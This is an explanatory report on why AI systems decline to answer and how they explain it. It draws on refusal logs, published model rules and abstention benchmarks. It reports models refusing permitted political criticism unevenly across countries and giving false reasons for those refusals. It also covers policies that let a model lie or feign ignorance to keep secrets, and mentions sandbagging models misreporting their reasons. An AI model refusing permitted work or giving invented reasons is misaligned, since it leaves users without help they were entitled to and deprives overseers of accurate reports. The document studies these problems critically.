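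Suppose a filter blocks a user's message and the user asks, "Why didn't you answer?" Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, requires them to remove or reword the blocked message before the conversation can continue. The model may therefore receive the follow-up question without the original one. It could truthfully reply that it has no record of the original question and that a filter may have stopped it. If it explains which of its principles the question violated, it is making up that explanation.

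In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) observed filters from outside. In March 2025 they put 80 politically sensitive questions to five Chinese chat services, in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and decrypted the traffic between the services and their own browser. All five services blocked some incoming questions and some outgoing answers, and three also blocked some after a web search. When the researchers asked Alibaba's Qwen who the leader of China was, the model wrote that it was Xi Jinping, but the user saw a message about a connection problem and a warning that the output might be inappropriate.

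Doubao, a ByteDance service, replaced blocked answers with "Sorry, I can't answer your question", which looked like an ordinary reply from the model. DeepSeek's interface didn't show whether a filter had blocked the question or the model had refused it. The researchers could tell only from the decrypted traffic.

### Refusals to criticise governments

*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) could draw only on the replies of the ten models it tested. The study is by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews decisions about content on Meta's platforms, such as Facebook. The Board tested models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in March and published the results in July.

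The researchers used seven kinds of request. Two asked for criticism (a protest flyer or a satirical limerick), three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and two asked for content that justified violence or joked about it. Each request named one of four leaders or institutions in one of ten places. Five of the places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities, while the other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The researchers made every request five times, sending 14,000 requests in total, and got 13,524 replies.

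| Type of request | Refused, restrictive places | Refused, permissive places |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critical flyer or limerick | 34% | 14% |
| Yes-or-no opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Content about violence | 92% | 94% |

The gap in refusal rates for flyers and limericks varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% of those requests for restrictive places and 16% for permissive ones, while Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% and 0%. Grok 4 Fast refused none. All the requests came from Australia, where the flyers would have been legal.

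The researchers wrote the system prompt, which told the models to follow the user's instructions exactly, and switched off the filters on the cloud services they used to access the models. That leaves training as the most likely source of the pattern, but the Oversight Board could not tell whether the models had picked it up from their training data or a developer had put it there deliberately.

The models' explanations did not settle the matter. Some refusals gave no reason. Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer against the King of Thailand, saying it couldn't violate laws against insulting the monarchy. DeepSeek-V3 cited the safety of people who might be associated with a flyer against the Saudi government. Claude Sonnet 4 declined four out of five requests for a flyer against President Erdogan of Turkey, explaining in one reply that its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless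 of country". But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III, so its refusals can't have come from a rule it applied to every political figure.

Respect for local law doesn't explain the whole pattern either. Taiwan counts as permissive, but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. The refusal rates also include replies in which the AI never said it was refusing, because the researchers counted a limerick as a refusal if it contained no criticism of its target.

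The Oversight Board warns that a model's reasons do not reliably explain its behaviour. Suzor, a Board member who led the study, calls the models' confident explanations potentially "highly misleading" in his article *An Export We Don't Want*. But Claude's false reason was still useful to the researchers, because it stated a rule about every political figure that they could compare with what Claude wrote about other political figures. Llama 4 Maverick often replied only that it couldn't help, which gave them nothing to compare.

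### Refusal codes and logs

The Oversight Board recommends that companies tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has affected a reply, and say what the restriction was and where it applies. A model can't reliably explain this itself, so the system around it has to record which layer affected the reply.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when a filter blocks a request to a recent Claude model, the developer's software usually receives a category and a short explanation. The categories cover cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and other harms. The category for competing models enforces Anthropic's commercial terms, which a developer couldn't tell from "I can't help with that". If another Claude model takes over the request, the response also records which model's filter declined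 it and in what category.

These codes go to the developer's software, so a user learns the reason only if the developer passes it on. They identify the type of rule but don't show that the request broke it. Anthropic notes that harmless work can trigger most of the categories. When the model itself refuses, it replies in ordinary text with no code. An overseer who counted only the codes would miss every refusal that comes from training, probably including most of those in the Oversight Board's study.

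More detailed codes could cover more of the reasons an AI doesn't answer. In *Would AI Lie to You?*, published in Communications of the ACM, Natalie Bidnick Andreas of the University of Texas at Austin proposes codes that would show whether a model withheld an answer for safety reasons or lacked the information. Andreas also wants developers to log when and why a model refuses, and to open the logs to independent reviewers.

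*Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) gives a draft specification for such a log. The system records each request as an "attempt" before any safety check begins, then records exactly one outcome: a refusal, a generated reply or an error. The outcomes should therefore add up to the number of attempts. If a log shows 1,000 attempts, 700 generated replies, 250 refusals and 20 errors, an auditor can ask what happened to the other 30. The log stores a cryptographic fingerprint of each prompt instead of its text, so an auditor who had sent a test question could look it up without reading other people's messages.

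The sum works only for requests that the operator logs. If the operator deletes an attempt along with its outcome, the numbers still add up, although a separate record of the log's entries could reveal the deletion. Kamimura also notes that a logged refusal shows only that the system claimed to refuse at a particular time, not that refusing was right.

The draft would do little to distinguish the reasons, because the fields for the reason, the policy and the type of risk are all optional. It has no dedicated field for the layer, though operators can add their own fields. An "I don't know" would presumably be recorded as a generated reply, like any ordinary answer. A field for the layer would be easy to add but harder to fill in, because a person or program would have to recognise the model's own refusals from their wording.

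### Why not rely on logs and tests?

One objection is that overseers should ignore what a model says about itself and rely on logs and tests. A log records what the system did, whereas a stated reason is just more output from the system under examination. A sandbagging model could lie about its reasons too, and an honest one may know nothing about the filter that blocked it. Someone with full access can read the system prompt, switch off the filters and ask the question again. (There are also ways to test a stated reason directly.)

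This is a good argument for giving overseers more access. Developers already have it and should rarely need to rely on what a model says. But outside auditors often have only the replies. The Oversight Board could not see how the models had been trained, and Ablove and colleagues had to decrypt their own traffic to find the filters. Kamimura was responding to an incident in January 2026, when xAI's Grok generated millions of harmful images while the company said its moderation was working, and outsiders had no way to check that claim.

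Logs also don't show when a model lacks the information to answer. A filter's log can show why an answer never arrived, but in this case no layer blocks anything, so there is nothing to record. In the 100-question test, the model's own words may be the tester's only evidence of which of the 60 questions it couldn't answer and which it declined to answer.

An auditor can use a model's reasons without trusting them. Tax offices start from what people say they owe, compare it with other records and investigate some returns. They have more reason to believe someone who reports a large income than someone who reports a small one. Similarly, "I won't say" suggests that the model may know something dangerous, which a model or developer trying to look harmless would not claim. "I don't know" makes the model look safer, so it needs more checking. A tester choosing safeguards should not lower the estimate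 from 75% to 30% just because the model said "I don't know" 60 times.

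## When may an AI keep its reason to itself?

A true reason can be useful to both users and overseers, but that doesn't mean an assistant should always give one. Sometimes the reason would reveal what the assistant is protecting. If the bank's assistant tells the customer, "Only your mother can ask for her balance", it has confirmed that the mother has an account there.

An assistant that doesn't answer might have three duties: to say that it isn't answering, to say why, and never to give a false reason. Four possible replies to the question about the mother's balance show how an assistant can meet some of these duties but not others.

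| Reply | Says it isn't answering? | Says why? | Gives a false reason? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Balances change daily, and customers can check theirs in the app." | No | No | No |
| "I can't help with that." | Yes | No | No |
| "I don't discuss other people's finances." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "I have no access to account balances." | Yes | No | Yes |

The remark about the app, which resembles the vague replies that participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment liked best, may leave the customer unsure whether the assistant understood the question. "I can't help with that" removes that doubt, though "can't" may not be the right word for a refusal. The claim to have no access is the worst of the four because it may send the customer to other staff, who will also refuse.

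An assistant can usually avoid giving a false reason easily, by giving none, and it can admit that it isn't answering in one sentence. Most of the disagreement is about whether it should say why, because doing so can have much greater drawbacks when the reason is itself sensitive.

Someone who thinks users are owed reasons would hold an assistant to all three duties, arguing that people can't object to a rule they have never heard of. A more moderate position is open refusal, which makes the reason optional but still requires the assistant to admit it isn't answering and not to lie about why. People who put confidentiality first would let the assistant break even those two duties to protect a secret. Anthropic's published rules are close to open refusal. OpenAI's rules put confidentiality first in some cases and require reasons in others.

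### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic trains Claude on a document called a constitution, which it treats as the final authority on how Claude should behave. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude may decline without saying why, but it may not hide that it is declining, for example by passing off deliberately weakened work as its best. A business that builds a product on Claude may restrict the topics Claude discusses, but Claude should still tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere.

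The constitution also sets a nearly absolute ban on lying, which rules out giving a false reason for not answering. Claude may decline to reveal its system prompt or to say which company's model a product runs on, but it shouldn't deny being Claude.

Under these rules, both "I can't help with that" and the reply that gives the privacy rule would be acceptable answers about the mother's balance. The weakness is that Claude decides when to give a reason, so a model that nearly always withheld its reasons would technically comply while telling users and overseers very little about why it declined.

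### When OpenAI lets a model lie

OpenAI's rules are more detailed and allow more concealment. The 27 October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, ranks what a model can do when a question touches on something confidential (OpenAI, 2025). From best to worst, the outcomes are a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, a lie of commission (an outright false statement), and revealing the secret.

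In one of OpenAI's examples, a model has a hidden instruction never to use the word "delve". If a user asks whether its instructions include that word, the model should reply, "Sorry, I can't help with that." A "yes" would reveal the instruction, and a "no" would be a lie. OpenAI notes that the model would have declined even if the word had not been there, so declining doesn't reveal whether it is.

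In another version of the example, the instruction is marked strictly confidential, and the user keeps probing, asking whether the model recognises the text "Never use the word". OpenAI wants the model to reply that this could be the start of a phrase or part of a guideline, and to ask for more context. Declining would now give the secret away, because the model wouldn't have declined if the user had guessed wrong. The user then asks whether it has seen the text recently, yes or no. OpenAI wants the model to say no, and labels that answer a lie of commission.

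OpenAI permits such a lie only as a last resort, either to protect information that higher-level instructions explicitly label confidential or when a user is clearly trying in bad faith to trick the model into revealing its instructions. It doesn't permit lies to protect an instruction that merely seems private. If a developer has banned "delve" without asking for secrecy and a user asks whether the model is allowed to say it, the model should admit that it isn't.

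The same reasoning extends to dangerous knowledge, with more worrying results. In another example, a user describes mixing three chemicals in a certain order and asks if the model knows of any applications. The mixture is a chemical weapon, and the user is looking for confirmation. OpenAI prefers that the model say it isn't aware of any applications, but that the process sounds like some kind of industrial synthesis. OpenAI classes this as a lie of omission, but "I'm not aware" is a false statement about what the model knows, so the model is feigning ignorance. The reply could also hurt someone, because it would reassure a person who had found those instructions in a relative's garage and wanted to know whether to call the police.

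Developers can also tell an AI to give a false reason to protect a business secret. OpenAI imagines a company that has built a chatbot called Fred on GPT-4 and tells it to say it doesn't know whether it is based on GPT-4. OpenAI wants Fred to obey, though it warns that using a model to mislead people may break its usage policies. Fred could keep the secret just as well without lying by saying, "I don't discuss which model I'm built on", provided it gave that reply whatever model it was built on.

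In other situations, OpenAI asks for more openness than Anthropic's general rule does. If local law forces a model to leave something out, the model must tell the user in every affected reply what type of information is missing and why. This is close to what the Oversight Board wants from all companies. If a model has been told to use only metric units and is asked for the distance to the sun in miles, it should say that it can't answer in miles before giving the distance in kilometres, because switching units without comment would mislead the user.

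### Changes to the Model Spec

OpenAI has revised these rules several times. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noticed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, his review of the original *Model Spec*, that the model in one example avoided saying it wouldn't help with a question about sports news. An earlier version of the Spec also asked the model to briefly state its "inability" when it refused, though that word describes lacking a search tool better than it describes following a policy.

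According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both changes concern abstention, where giving the honest reason rarely reveals a secret.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a larger reorganisation on 29 October 2026, which grouped the guidance around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises one of them, honesty and transparency, as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The 2025 version also had a general rule against lying, but its exceptions allowed feigned ignorance, so the new value may not rule it out even though it seems to.

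Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and called them similar in philosophy and practice. The order in which instructions override each other is fundamentally unchanged, and users and developers can still explicitly override the rules that OpenAI places at "user level". In 2025 the rule against lying was one of these. If it still is, a developer can order Fred to say that it isn't sure. Some exceptions may not have survived, however, and the lie of last resort is the one most worth checking.

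OpenAI also measures how well its models follow the Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested six models on 596 short conversations and had another AI model grade the replies. Overall compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. Guo and Wolfe list honesty and transparency among the areas that improved. In almost every main section of the Spec, GPT-5 Thinking scored highest and GPT-4o lowest, with a gap of at least ten percentage points.

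These scores are weak evidence of how models handle confidential information, because the test used everyday conversations without trick questions like the "delve" one. It also had fewer than three conversations for each of the 225 points it covered. And following the Spec isn't the same as being honest, since a model that obeyed a developer's order to say it wasn't sure whether it was based on GPT-4 would count as compliant.

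### How a refusal can give away a secret

OpenAI is right that an honest refusal can leak information. US government agencies have the same problem when someone asks for secret records, and their standard reply is to neither confirm nor deny that the records exist.

In 1974 the CIA used a ship called the *Glomar Explorer* to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. The journalist Harriet Phillippi later asked the agency, under the Freedom of Information Act, for records of its efforts to keep the story out of the press. The CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that such records existed, and lawyers now call this a Glomar response. It works only if an agency also gives it when there are no records, because otherwise the response would reveal that records exist.

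The same is true of the model with the secret instruction. Suppose a user thinks there is an even chance that the instructions contain the word "delve", and the model declines to answer only when they do. A refusal then proves that the word is there.

Now suppose that the model also declines in 20% of the cases in which the word is absent. Given 100 sets of instructions with the word and 100 without, it declines all of the first group and 20 of the second. So 100 of the 120 refusals, or 83%, come from instructions that contain the word. In general, if p is the probability the user gave beforehand to the word being there, and q is the share of cases without the word in which the model declines, the user's probability after a refusal should be p / (p + (1 − p)q).

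| Harmless cases in which the model declines | User's belief after a refusal |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 100% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 80% | 56% |
| 100% | 50% |

Only a model that always declines leaves the user's belief unchanged. The middle rows understate how much the user can learn, because they assume that the user asks once. If the model decides at random each time whether to decline a harmless question, the user can learn more by asking again. When the model declines harmless questions 20% of the time, two refusals in a row raise the user's belief to 96%, and three raise it to 99%. To prevent this, the model would have to treat the same question the same way every time, however the user phrased it, which is hard for a system whose output is partly random.

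Refusals can also reveal a secret a little at a time. OpenAI points out that a determined user could reconstruct the whole secret by guessing each next word and watching for a refusal. If the secret is ten words long and each word has 1,000 candidates, there are 10³⁰ possible combinations. Guessing one word at a time takes at most 10,000 questions, which a program could ask in an afternoon.

A model that always declines will refuse harmless questions too. In the "delve" case this hardly matters, because almost nobody has an honest need to know whether a hidden instruction contains a particular word. A model could decline every question about the wording of its instructions, including whether it recognises a phrase from them, and few users would notice.

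This weakens the case for OpenAI's lie of last resort. If a model says "no" whether or not the word is present, anyone who knows the policy learns nothing from the answer, and their belief stays at 50%. A blanket refusal has the same effect. The *Model Spec* is public, so a serious attacker will probably know the policy. The lie therefore works better than a refusal only against people who haven't read it, and it gives everyone else a reason to doubt the model's other denials. The lie's one advantage is that it can still work after a model has answered several probing questions and can't start declining without giving something away, whereas a refusal has to be part of a policy already in place.

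A blanket refusal can also come with a true reason. "I don't discuss the wording of any instructions I may have" is true whatever the instructions contain, and even if there are none. OpenAI gives "I can't reveal the contents of the system message" as an example of a mistake, presumably because it confirms that there is a system message. That is stricter than it needs to be here, because the words "any" and "may" avoid confirming that instructions exist.

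US law also treats a secret separately from the reason for keeping it. In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976), a federal appeals court accepted that an agency might have to refuse to confirm or deny that records exist (a Glomar response), but required it to explain its grounds publicly in as much detail as possible. An agency also can't give a Glomar response about something the government has officially acknowledged. AI developers could follow both rules by publishing the categories of information their models will neither confirm nor deny, with the grounds for each, and dropping a category once the information is public. A user who got no reason in the conversation could then find one in the policy.

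### Unpublished weaknesses in cryptography

Always declining does much more harm when many people have good reasons to ask. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the new US standards for encryption that can resist quantum computers. They don't say which current systems are affected.

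The statement is a fair example of open refusal. The companies say they have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exact discovery timelines, so readers know what is missing. They don't explicitly give their reasons, but open refusal doesn't require them to.

They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The calculation above implies that these safeguards could leak information, though nothing in the statement suggests that they do. Suppose ten encryption systems might be affected but only one is, and an attacker asks a public model to help analyse each one. If the model declines only for the weak system, the attacker learns which one it is. If it also declines for two others, the attacker has three candidates instead of ten. The attacker learns nothing only if the model treats all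 ten alike.

A model's refusals could reveal the weakness even if the model doesn't know about it, as may well be the case for public models. The people who design its safeguards might know, and if they make a filter stricter about one area of mathematics than another, the difference could show where the problem lies. Attackers could also compare refusals before and after the new safeguards. If a model used to help with two systems and now helps with only one, the change is a clue, even if the new rule looks reasonable on its own.

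The safest approach is for people who don't know the secret to write the rule. If the weakness has no influence on which questions the model declines, its refusals can't reveal anything about the weakness. "Attacks on widely used cryptography" is a promising category because it is broad and doesn't depend on which systems are broken. It can also serve as the stated reason, since a model that says "I don't help develop attacks on widely used cryptography" tells the truth without singling out any system.

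But a broad rule stops a lot of legitimate work. In the example, the model turns away researchers studying nine sound systems to hide one weak one. The companies themselves say that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them, and quote the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The rule could exclude systems that have already been publicly declared unaffected by the weaknesses, so that models could still help people test the new quantum-resistant standards. It could also end once most organisations have replaced the older systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027.

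### Privacy, misuse and preaching

Most refusals don't involve secrets of this kind, and the other grounds for keeping quiet about a reason are weaker.

Privacy comes closest to justifying an unexplained refusal, because even a refusal can reveal something personal. If a bank's assistant says "we have no customer by that name" about some people and "I can't discuss that account" about others, anyone can use it to find out who banks there. Similarly, the FBI often refuses to confirm or deny that it has files on a named individual (a "Glomar response"), because confirming that a file exists would damage the person's reputation. The bank's assistant can avoid revealing who its customers are by giving the same reason in every case: "I can't say whether anyone else has an account here, or discuss it if they do." Honest customers lose nothing, because the assistant wouldn't have given them another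 person's balance anyway. In OpenAI's example of a privacy refusal, the model also gives its reason. Asked for a mayor's personal mobile number, it says that it can't provide private contact information and offers the office number instead.

Another worry is that reasons help people who mean harm. If a model explains that it declined because the request named a particular toxin, the user can remove the name and try again. OpenAI also notes that a detailed policy on hazardous information may contain some of the information it is meant to protect, so a model that quoted the policy could give that information to an attacker. These are good arguments against giving specific reasons, but not against giving general ones such as "I don't give instructions for making weapons", which reveal almost nothing that the refusal hadn't already revealed.

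A general reason doesn't tell an honest user who set off the rule by accident exactly what went wrong. That detail would help the user, but it would also help an attacker. Where the potential harm is severe, it makes sense to give the user only the general category of the problem. The precise trigger can go into a log for overseers, who need it more and are less likely to misuse it. When a user asks for help cheating at a video game, the risk is so small that the model may as well explain its refusal fully.

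Developers also worry that explanations sound preachy. In May 2025, Anthropic's published system prompt for its Claude 4 models told them not to say why they were declining, because it "comes across as preachy and annoying". The complaint is reasonable, but the instruction also rules out explanations that don't preach. OpenAI handles this better in an example where a user asks why the model won't write erotica. It counts both a bare refusal to discuss the question and a moral defence of the policy as mistakes. In the preferred reply, the model says that it follows OpenAI's policies, which currently prohibit sexually explicit content, and that this may change. This gives the reason without judging the user, and tells them whose rule it is if they want to complain.

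A model may also have no reliable account of why it declined. If it declined out of a habit from training, pressing it for a reason could just produce a plausible guess. In that case, saying "I'm not going to help with this, and I'm not certain why" is better than inventing a policy, even if it sounds odd coming from an assistant.

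## Can a model tell which reason applies?

A model that never lies can still give a false reason for not answering, because it may be unable to tell which reason applies. To give the true reason, it has to notice that a question shouldn't get a straight answer, identify why, and act on both in its reply.

A customer might ask a bank's AI assistant when the bank stopped charging for replacement cards, when in fact it never charged for them. If the assistant doesn't notice a problem with the question, it may reply "in 2019". If it notices a problem but can't tell what it is, it may reply "I don't have that information". Even if it can tell that the bank never charged, it may reply "in 2019" because training has given it a strong habit of answering.

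So an assistant that answers "in 2019" may have missed the false premise, or it may have detected the premise and answered anyway. Developers need to know which, because an assistant that missed it needs more knowledge or better checking, while one that detected it needs to use the knowledge it already has.

### How often models decline when they should

Most research on whether models can recognize questions with no good answer measures how often they abstain from them. For AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues collected 20 datasets with more than 35,000 such questions, mixed them with answerable ones, and sorted them into six scenarios. A small AI model, Llama 3.1 8B, classifies each reply as abstaining or not, and it matched human labels on 88% of a sample. The main score is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which a model abstained.

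Recall measures whether a model abstains, not whether it identifies the right reason. A caveat, a request for clarification and "I don't know" all count as abstention, so a model that replies "I don't know" to a question with a false premise gets full credit. A model that detects the false premise but answers anyway gets none, so recall can also understate how often models notice false premises.

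In 2025, the recall of leading models ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on one set of medical questions. Size made almost no difference to the average scores of Llama models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

Newer models share some of these weaknesses. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on one dataset from each scenario. The table shows the models' recall.

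| Scenario | What is wrong with the question | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer unknown | It has no documented, agreed answer | 100% | 96% | 83% |
| Underspecified intent | It is unclear what the user means | 100% | 84% | 96% |
| Subjective | The answer depends on personal views | 86% | 93% | 100% |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | 73% | 36% | 20% |
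| Underspecified context | The background lacks a necessary detail | 62% | 68% | 62% |
| False premise | It assumes something untrue | 56% | 59% | 67% |

The samples seem to have been small. Every score for subjective questions is a multiple of one-fourteenth, which suggests there were 14 such questions, so small gaps between models mean little. The low scores for stale questions may also be partly unfair. Kirichenko and colleagues counted a question as stale if its answer had changed since the models they tested in 2025 were trained, and a newer model may have learned the new answer.

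The scores for missing context and false premises are harder to explain away. All three models failed to abstain on about a third or more of these questions. Pan, Zhao and colleagues trained an open model with only 8 billion parameters to abstain, and it did almost as well, scoring 57% on missing context and 52% on false premises.

Models do much worse when the problem lies in their surroundings rather than in the text. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, tested models on videos of homes, with 1,636 questions that a household robot should decline to answer. People abstained from 91% of them. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, abstained from 43%, and its recall depended heavily on the reason:

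- It abstained from 86% of questions that the video couldn't settle, such as who put a vase on a table.
- It abstained from 40% of questions with a false premise, such as what a teddy bear is made of when there isn't one.
- It abstained from only 4% of questions with an ambiguous reference, such as what is on "the white cabinet" when the room has several.

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) reports a similar pattern in six leading models that were given pictures and instructions for a robot. They abstained 41.3% of the time when the object in the instruction was missing, but only 2.6% of the time when several objects matched the description. A model can't tell from the wording alone that "What is on the white cabinet?" is ambiguous, because the same question is clear in a room with one white cabinet.

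### More reasoning, fewer abstentions

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models that reason at length before replying with the ordinary chat models that their developers had started from. The reasoning models were 24% worse on average at declining to answer bad questions. They were worse even in maths and science, where such models usually excel. When a problem lacked an essential detail, the reasoning models often made one up.

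The researchers also varied how long the models could reason. When they raised the limit for a model called s1.1 from 512 tokens (pieces of words) to 4,096, it solved more of the answerable maths problems. But on the unanswerable ones, it abstained no more often in one dataset and less often in another.

Later work found the same tendency. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares six reasoning models with their ordinary versions and reports a wider gap between answering and abstaining in the reasoning models. In the robot tests of *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, GPT-5.4 abstained less often at higher reasoning settings. However, Kirichenko and colleagues got mixed results when they varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1, so more reasoning doesn't always make abstention worse. They suggest that reasoning models have this tendency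 because developers reward them for correct answers, which teaches them to be definite.

The models' written reasoning gives a clue about where the failure happens. Kirichenko and colleagues found that this reasoning often included doubts even when the final answer was definite. This is only weak evidence that the models detected a problem and failed to act on it, because doubts also appeared in their reasoning about answerable questions. When the researchers counted doubts in the reasoning as abstentions, they also counted more answerable questions as abstentions, especially with s1.1, whose developers had trained it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work.

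### Choosing the right reason from a list

To test whether models can identify a problem, researchers need questions with known problems. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) made them by damaging 100 good questions. Each came with a passage containing the answer, and all the leading models in the study had answered it correctly. Four AI models then rewrote each question or passage using one of 176 recipes, each of which introduces a particular defect.

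The recipes can be mild, medium or severe. A mild one leaves a small flaw that shouldn't stop a competent model from answering. The medium and severe ones make the question unanswerable. The researchers kept a rewritten question only if all four AI models agreed that it had the intended defect, which gave them 1,600 test items. A human expert checked 180 of these and approved 93%.

The tested models had to either answer or choose one of six refusal codes, all of which are abstentions as this report uses the term. The examples below come from *RefusalBench*, and the last column shows why the choice of code matters to a user.

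| Defect | Example | Sensible next step for the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguity | "Bat" could mean the animal or the sports equipment | Say which one they meant |
| Contradiction | The passage gives revenue as both $10 million and $12 million | Find out which figure is right |
| Missing information | The passage doesn't name the chief executive | Look in another document |
| False premise | The question is about a "Mars division" that doesn't exist | Correct the question |
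| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for a city's average income, but the passage gives two people's salaries | Look for city-wide statistics |
| Not a factual question | The question asks which painting is more beautiful, but the passage gives only their sizes | Ask for opinions |

Muhamed and colleagues measured detection (whether a model declined when it should) separately from classification (whether it chose the right code). GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but it also declined over 60% of the answerable ones. Its accuracy in choosing the code was 54.1%. Claude 4 Sonnet did best, declining with the right code on 73% of the defective questions.

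Scores fell sharply on a second test, in which the models had to work from several documents. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, declined with the right code 47.4% of the time, and Claude 4 Sonnet did so 36.1% of the time. On the single-passage test, giving Claude up to 4,096 tokens for extra reasoning improved its score by less than one percentage point.

The models' most common mistake was to wrongly choose missing information as the reason. They chose this code in 25% of all their responses on the single-passage test, often when the real problem was ambiguity or the wrong level of detail. Missing information was the easiest defect for them to identify, but they hardly ever identified the wrong level of detail correctly.

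Accuracy on that easy category overstates how well the models identify reasons, because a model that always reports missing information will be right whenever information is missing. Suppose a model sees 100 questions with each defect. It reports missing information for 90 of the questions that lack information, 40 of the ambiguous ones and 40 of those with the wrong level of detail. Only 90 of these 170 reports, or 53%, are correct. For a user who relies on the stated reason, that percentage matters more than the 90% accuracy on questions that lack information.

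The models' stated confidence was little help. When asked, they reported the highest possible confidence in more than 73% of responses, but they were right only 40% to 69% of the time.

*RefusalBench* covers only some of the reasons an assistant might have for not answering. All the defects it tests lie in the question or the supplied text, and no code means "I won't say", so the test can't show whether models confuse ignorance with refusal. It also gives models a list to choose from, which an assistant explaining itself in its own words would not have.

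### Stopping a model halfway

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, looked for cases where a model recognises that a problem is unsolvable but doesn't say so in its reply. They gave five open reasoning models 1,000 maths problems that were unsolvable because of a flaw, such as a missing number or an impossible condition. They told the models to reply "I don't know" and explain why if a problem seemed unsolvable.

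Most of the models still abstained less than half the time. In some failures, the model gave a complete solution based on invented details, such as a $9.99 handling charge. In others, it repeated itself until it reached a limit of 10,000 tokens, sometimes after stating that the problem lacked information.

The researchers then interrupted the reasoning at several points and told the model to answer immediately. In more than half of the cases where a model had kept repeating its reasoning, it could correctly answer "I don't know". This also happened in a notable share of the cases where it had invented details, and more often in larger models.

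A model might say "I don't know" by luck, so the researchers also asked it at each point to explain why the problem was unanswerable. A high percentage of the explanations were correct. But this question tells the model that the problem has a flaw. A student who overlooks a missing number may find it when the teacher asks what is missing. Similarly, some of the explanations may show only that the models could recognise the flaw once told there was one, not that they had already noticed it.

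Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by examining the models' activations, the numbers that each layer produces for every token as a model processes text. They trained linear probes (simple classifiers that read a property off the activations) on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. They did not tell the models that any of the problems were flawed. As the models reasoned, the probes got better at telling new answerable problems from unanswerable ones, and most were over 80% accurate by the end.

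The researchers also used this kind of signal to change the models' behaviour. Their method monitors the signal during reasoning and steers the model towards abstaining when the signal suggests that the problem is unanswerable. The abstention rate rose from 17% to 61% for the weakest model and from 54% to 78% for the strongest. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most about 2.5 percentage points. Much of the information needed to abstain must therefore have been available already.

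The models were also good at giving the reason when they abstained. Without any intervention, the weakest abstained on 17% of the flawed problems and gave a correct reason on 14%, while the strongest abstained on 54% and gave a correct reason on 48%. This implies that between 85% and 92% of each model's abstentions came with a correct reason, far better than the scores on *RefusalBench*. This is probably because a maths problem gives a model few ways to get the reason wrong. If it abstains because it can't calculate the answer without a missing number, it has already identified the reason.

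### Finding a direction for "impossible"

Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, asked whether models recognise an impossible question before they write anything. The impossible questions broke formal rules. For example, cot(−540°) is undefined, but a model may reply that it is 0. They built 800 pairs of maths prompts and 800 pairs of coding prompts, where each pair had an answerable and an impossible version, and tested 11 models with 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

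They looked for a single direction in the activations that separates the two kinds of prompt. A simplified example shows the idea. Suppose a layer produced only two numbers per prompt, and they averaged (1, 2) for answerable prompts and (1, 5) for impossible ones. The difference is (0, 3), so impossibility points along the second number, and a high second number in a new prompt suggests that it is impossible. Real layers produce thousands of numbers, but the method is much the same:

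1. Run each prompt through the model and record the activations at one layer, before the model starts its reply.
2. Find the 100 directions in which answerable prompts vary most, which mainly reflect things like topic and format, and remove them from all the activations.
3. Subtract the average for answerable prompts from the average for impossible ones, and scale the result to length one.
4. Take prompts that played no part in the calculation, and score each by how closely its activations point in this direction.

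In random pairs of one impossible and one answerable prompt, this score was higher for the impossible one about 94% of the time. Even without the second step, the figure was 91%.

Du and Hu then compared this direction with the one for safety refusals. Earlier research had found that a single direction largely controls whether a model refuses harmful requests. Researchers find it similarly, by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model comply with harmful ones.

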